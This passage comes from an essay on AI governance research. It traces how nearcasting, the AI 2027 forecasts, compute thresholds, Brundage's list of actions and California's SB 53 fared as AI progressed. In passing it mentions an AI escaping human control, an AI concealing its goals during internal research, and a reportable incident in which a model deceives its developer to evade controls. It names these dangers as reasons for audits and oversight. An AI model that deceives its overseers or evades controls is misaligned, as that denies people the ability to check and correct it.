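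In the joint essay, the *AI 2027* group wants information to flow out of AI companies because it expects AI to start improving itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor want it because openness is useful on many views of the future. A legislator who hears the same request from both can act on it without choosing a forecast. That makes the advice more valuable, even if it adds nothing to its content. Signatures from two rival camps are one of the few things that might plausibly double the value of the invented generic list, which would be enough to put it ahead of the other three projects. But a researcher who writes the same list without a rival gets none of this benefit.

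The missing reasons matter when someone has to fill in the details. Both camps support auditing, but an auditor looking for ordinary product failures can test a model shortly before its release. An auditor looking for an AI that conceals its goals while doing the company's research would need continuous access to systems that the public never sees. These audits have different costs, and an official can't choose between them without deciding which danger she is worried about. In the 2023 survey, experts rated audits 1.8 and equal treatment of internal and external deployment only 1.0, so agreement on the first didn't guarantee agreement on the second.

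One camp may also drop a shared position like this before the other does. Both camps oppose giving *current* AI systems control of critical infrastructure. The *AI 2027* group adds in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that AI systems are aligned or adequately controlled. When a company claims to have shown this, the two camps may find that they agreed on less than they thought.

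Conditional plans could carry this kind of agreement further. The joint essay ends by proposing research on metrics that would show early whether the world is heading for the future in *AI 2027* or the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and the group was already working on them. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which measures what AI agents can do, into an early warning system for agents that cross important thresholds. This research is specific, and it is robust because the scenarios differ and nobody yet knows which one is coming.

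With such a metric, the two camps could agree to a rule that neither would accept unconditionally. For example, a law might give auditors continuous access to a company's internal systems once AI does half of the company's research. Narayanan and Kapoor could support this law at little sacrifice if they expect AI never to reach that threshold, and they have written that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* group could support it because they expect AI to reach the threshold within years.

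The bargain would have upfront costs, since auditors must be trained before they are needed. The camps would also have to choose a trigger that outsiders can observe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people may not be able to tell whether someone has built AGI even afterward, so a law triggered by "AGI" might never take effect. The share of a company's research that AI does would be easier to define, but only the company would know it until outsiders had a way to check.

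## Case histories: research built on one premise, and research built to avoid one

We can tell whether an official could act on a recommendation by reading it, but we have to follow it for a few years to learn whether anyone did and whether it was still good advice when the world changed. In AI governance, three well-known pieces of work each relied on one premise that later came under strain, and two others were meant to hold on almost any premise.

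### Nearcasting: advanced AI in a world like today's

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky tried to decide which grants and other actions would make advanced AI go well, and found he could say very little, because many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. For example, a leading company should probably slow down if the main danger is that an AI escapes human control, but should perhaps hurry if the main danger is that a reckless rival builds advanced AI first.

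He responded with an approach he called *nearcasting*, which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. In his scenario, an imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It trains its systems largely by trial and error, with people rewarding behaviour they approve of. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a less careful competitor overtaking the company.

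These details let Karnofsky ask questions that nobody can answer about AI in general, such as which safety measures Magma should work on during its months of delay, how likely they were to work, and when Magma should deploy a system it believed safe while competitors were close behind. He admitted that any nearcast would look silly in some respects with hindsight. His own put transformative AI a year away in a world like today's, which implies an extremely fast takeoff, and he expected reality to differ in this important way. But he thought repeated nearcasts would provide some feedback, since people could see how the advice changed as the world did.

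The nearcast's influence is hard to trace. Karnofsky borrowed much of the setting from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and wrote most of the follow-up work himself. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he announced that he would study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch early warnings of them, and which protections they would require. These are close to the questions he had asked about Magma, though the nearcast may not have led him to them. Having begun with a single scenario, he went on to argue for if-then commitments, a kind of conditional plan in which a company agrees in advance which protections it will adopt if its models gain a given capability.

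By November 2026, Karnofsky's assumptions had held up unevenly. Magma's leaders know that transformative AI is near, but informed people now disagree about whether the real companies are close to it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI then published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Magma's 6 to 24 months of slack also looks generous. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, partly because it could have helped competitors speed up their research, and a company with a long lead would have less reason to fear that.

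But the questions are still good, and anyone can update the nearcast by replacing the details of 2022 with those of 2026. Karnofsky tied his premise to "today" rather than to a year, so the passing of a particular date can't discredit it.

### *AI 2027*: a story with a date

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) attached dates to a similar premise. They found claims about the future often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, although this meant describing only one of many possible futures. At the time, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

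Writing a dated story made the team describe how far ahead a company would be in a given month and what its AI would be doing, which is how it discovered that a liability law might not change the company's decision. Critics could also check the story's details, which they could not do with a general call for "better foresight". One sceptic had hoped to ignore the scenario until its predictions failed, but instead went through the code behind its timelines forecast. The team conceded several mistakes, including circulating a graph that did not closely represent its own model.

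The story reached far more people than policy research usually does. The team says that almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and that members spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project also lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. One supporter thought timelines were probably longer but still doubted that any other title would have attracted as much attention.

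At first the premise weakened. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to what it called substantial errors in newspaper articles about the team's new forecasts. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed the date of humanity's possible destruction. The next month, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their preliminary update in July put the pace at about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

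These averages combined very different results. A critic in Second Thoughts pointed out that *uplift*, the speed-up that AI gives to people's work, was only 17% of what the team had predicted for that point. The 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the prediction, and a team member replied that it had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

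The premise then regained support. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. On 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

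Others dispute the update. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research. Whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything may depend on how fast companies can collect data in other fields, which METR didn't study. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with OpenAI's records of real internal work. Between June and October, the length of tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred.

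Anyone who had built a project on the scenario and abandoned it in February would have had good reason to reconsider nine months later. So a researcher who bets on a date should expect the evidence to shift in both directions before then, and allow for the time and effort lost by changing course twice.

Naming a year is still a liability. In his essay for Forethought, Ord observes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people read it as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. This warning matters more now than when he wrote it. In 2025 the date was part of an illustrative story, but in the headline of its November post the team forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments took the forecast seriously and imposed a pause, 2027 might pass without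 an intelligence explosion, and the forecasters would look wrong.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below. He would reject any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and any plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback if progress takes longer. Few of the bets or generic lists in this debate would pass both tests, but a good conditional plan could.

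### Compute thresholds: a premise written into law

Other researchers bet that an AI model's capability rises with the computing power used to train it. Through the early 2020s, models became more capable as developers used more computing power. If this pattern holds, a government can regulate the most capable models by counting the operations used in training.

This premise let people recommend a specific compute threshold. A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but can estimate how much computing will go into it. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29, so the company and the government can know in advance whether the rules will apply. Brundage, who worked on the subject at OpenAI, called compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and noted that very few firms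 supply it. Advice to regulate "the most capable models" would not rely on the premise, but companies would have to guess whether they were covered.

Governments adopted the idea quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters already doubted that one number suited every danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

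The premise soon weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it spent more computing time on each question. This extra computing happens when people use the model, so a training threshold doesn't count it. A company could stay under California's later limit by training a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then let it make a thousand attempts at every hard problem. In October 2024 Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he expected companies to compete by selling this extra computing to customers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models. Outside estimates put the computing behind its base model at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

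Evidence from late 2026 also weakens the premise. Tadepalli notes that METR didn't consider faster growth in training compute a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration. He thinks compute for experiments is a more likely cause. If he is right, compute still drives progress, but a company could speed up a great deal using compute that wouldn't count toward any training threshold.

The thresholds have survived in a reduced role. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting rule. The EU's threshold remains, but as a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or reach justify it. California and New York combine a 10²⁶ threshold with a revenue test. All three jurisdictions use training compute as a first filter for finding companies with enough money and chips to build dangerous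 systems. Compute still works fairly well for that purpose, so this bet has had quite high transfer, though mostly because lawmakers added other criteria.

### Brundage's list, four years later

Brundage, then at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that the field was putting too much effort into forecasting when AGI would arrive. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, he conceded that preparing for AGI in one year would differ from preparing for it in a hundred, but he thought the right actions, some of which he listed, were mostly the same across any more reasonable range.

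Because the list assumed no date for AGI, he could address people who thought talk of AGI was silly. Careful risk assessment, for example, is useful for AI systems people already use, and gives companies practice for the next generation. He could also act on his own advice. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that his teams had started its external red teaming programme and driven its first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks.

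| Brundage's item | What had happened by late 2026 | What still depends on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Better publication norms | System cards became common, but Anthropic withheld key evidence on its acceleration | Whether companies publish too much or too little |
| More rigorous risk assessment | Companies published safety frameworks, and METR staff worked inside Anthropic | How much testing must come before a company uses a model internally |
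| Coordination between developers | Companies made agreements with the White House | Whether to share safety methods or slow down together |
| Good people in companies and government | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board, but government still lacked expertise | Whether to train newcomers or move people who are already experts |
| Serious regulation | The EU and several US states had passed laws | Whether to build new institutions or use existing powers |
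| Basic safety and policy research | The field had grown, but alignment remained unsolved | Which research could finish in time |

All six headings still look right after four years of rapid change, which is impressive. But two researchers who agree on every heading could spend their time in opposite ways because they expect different timelines. In 2022, debates about publication norms were mostly about whether laboratories should withhold research that others might misuse. In November 2026, critics complained that Anthropic had withheld information outsiders needed to check whether an intelligence explosion was beginning.

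In 2022, Brundage wrote that realistic examples of different timelines leading to substantially different policies would change his mind. His own 2024 post seems to provide one, on regulation. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within the next few years at most. He thought this left little time to set up new institutions, so he was particularly interested in using existing legal powers and influencing how governments implemented laws they had already passed. Someone who expected the same systems in 2040 would have good reason to start on the new institutions.

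Commenters on Brundage's post had offered others. One safety researcher said they would scale up the best existing approaches if AGI were five years away, look for new concepts if it were ten, and mainly train people and clarify the problems if it were 20. Another argued that doubling the probability of AGI within ten years would justify spending twice as much on an expensive project that would be useful only if AGI came. Brundage agreed that funding a favoured AI laboratory might be more sensitive to timelines than his policy items, and said he would mention it as a prominent counterexample if he were rewriting the post.

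The list is also less robust to disagreements about anything other than timelines. One commenter thought nobody had any idea how to align AGI, so companies had little safety knowledge to share. They also guessed that most efforts to place well-intentioned people in AI companies had done more harm than good, and thought regulation might well be a bad idea. Brundage replied that he should have separated actions that don't depend on timelines in his own model from actions that every reasonable observer would support.

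He later changed his mind about forecasts, though he didn't withdraw the list. In 2024 he wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they think the situation is urgent, and that someone has to explain credibly why it is. Even if the best actions don't depend on the date, a government may need a forecast before it will take them. So researchers working on timelines and those working on robust advice may need each other more than his original argument implied.

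Brundage's "reasonable range" has changed too. His example in 2022 was that AGI would probably come this century but probably not in the next few years. By November 2026, several prominent forecasters expected an automated AI researcher the following year, while others thought this very unlikely. Brundage had accepted that plans should differ at the extreme of a one-year timeline, and some forecasts are now close to that.

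### From common advice to state law

In the joint essay, both camps accepted that AI developers should disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. This advice doesn't depend on any timeline or takeoff speed.

California was the first state to use this advice for a law on the most advanced AI. Its legislature had earlier passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut models down and to hire independent auditors every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has since passed its own law.

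A great deal of work separated the advice from the statute:

| Decision | Common advice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of advanced AI | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Which harms matter? | Serious risks | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage |
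| What must they report? | Safety incidents | Four defined kinds of incident, including a model that deceives its developer to evade controls |
| How quickly? | Promptly | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| To whom? | The government | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if the danger is imminent |
| What if they don't? | Usually unstated | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

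Each answer could have been different. New York's legislators started from much the same advice and chose a 72-hour reporting deadline. Settling such details takes knowledge of emergency services, corporate accounts and how AI models misbehave. A researcher who could supply that knowledge in 2024 or 2025 was more useful than one who endorsed incident reporting again.

The drafters also had to make bets, such as using the compute threshold, which assumes that training compute indicates capability. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. That would do little if the main danger came from products on sale, but it could matter a great deal if an AI were secretly doing its company's research. A similar measure on internal deployment was among the less popular ones in the 2023 survey, so a legislator who kept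 only the most popular advice might have left it out. The law is useful in several scenarios partly because it contains measures written for particular ones.

Independent checking was the weakest part in late 2026. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit, and it lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Meanwhile, AI companies decide how much access groups like METR receive. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

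A good audit law would have to answer questions that the general advice doesn't raise. METR disclosed that one co-author of its report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Its updated policy would require that person to withdraw from the work. METR doesn't take money from AI laboratories, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. Legislators would have to decide which of these connections should disqualify an auditor, in a field where few people outside the companies have the necessary skills.

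### Bets that nobody remembers

These five cases are a poor sample because people still talk about all of them. A commenter on Brundage's 2022 post, who had worked on machine learning since the late 1980s, recalled that researchers at that time vaguely expected AGI by about 2020. Progress slowed in the 1990s, and anyone who built a career or a policy proposal on that expectation is unlikely to appear in a list of influential bets.

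Kokotajlo had an audience for *AI 2027* partly because an earlier bet had gone well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens with his 2021 forecast of the next five years, which got most things right, though it placed American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. If that forecast had failed, far fewer people might have read the later one. Unsuccessful robust work is forgotten too, since nobody collects the sensible measures that governments ignored. Todd scored forecasters as a group, including those who did badly. A similar review of recommendations would start with everything that AI governance researchers published in, say, 2022, and follow up each piece whether or not anyone remembers it.

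Influence is also easier to see than benefit. A million visits to a website may have made some officials take AI more seriously, or encouraged some companies and governments to race. Another of Brundage's commenters worried that research on timelines could bring AI sooner by convincing people that they could build it within their lifetimes. Nobody has measured any of these effects for *AI 2027*. The spread of compute thresholds shows that lawmakers wanted a number they could write into a statute, but not whether those thresholds covered the models that most needed oversight. The state laws are too new for anyone to know which disasters, if any, they will prevent.

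We also can't compare any of these projects with a version that took the opposite approach. *AI 2027* might have persuaded fewer people, or more experts, if it had presented three dates with probabilities. When the team published revised forecasts, newspapers reported them as a delay to a single date, which is slight evidence that hedging wouldn't have prevented misreading. Brundage's list might have achieved more with a deadline beside each item, or readers who rejected the deadlines might have ignored the items. A funder could run a small test by commissioning a hedged and an unhedged version of the same policy paper, sending each to half of a group of officials, and asking them six months later what they had done with it.
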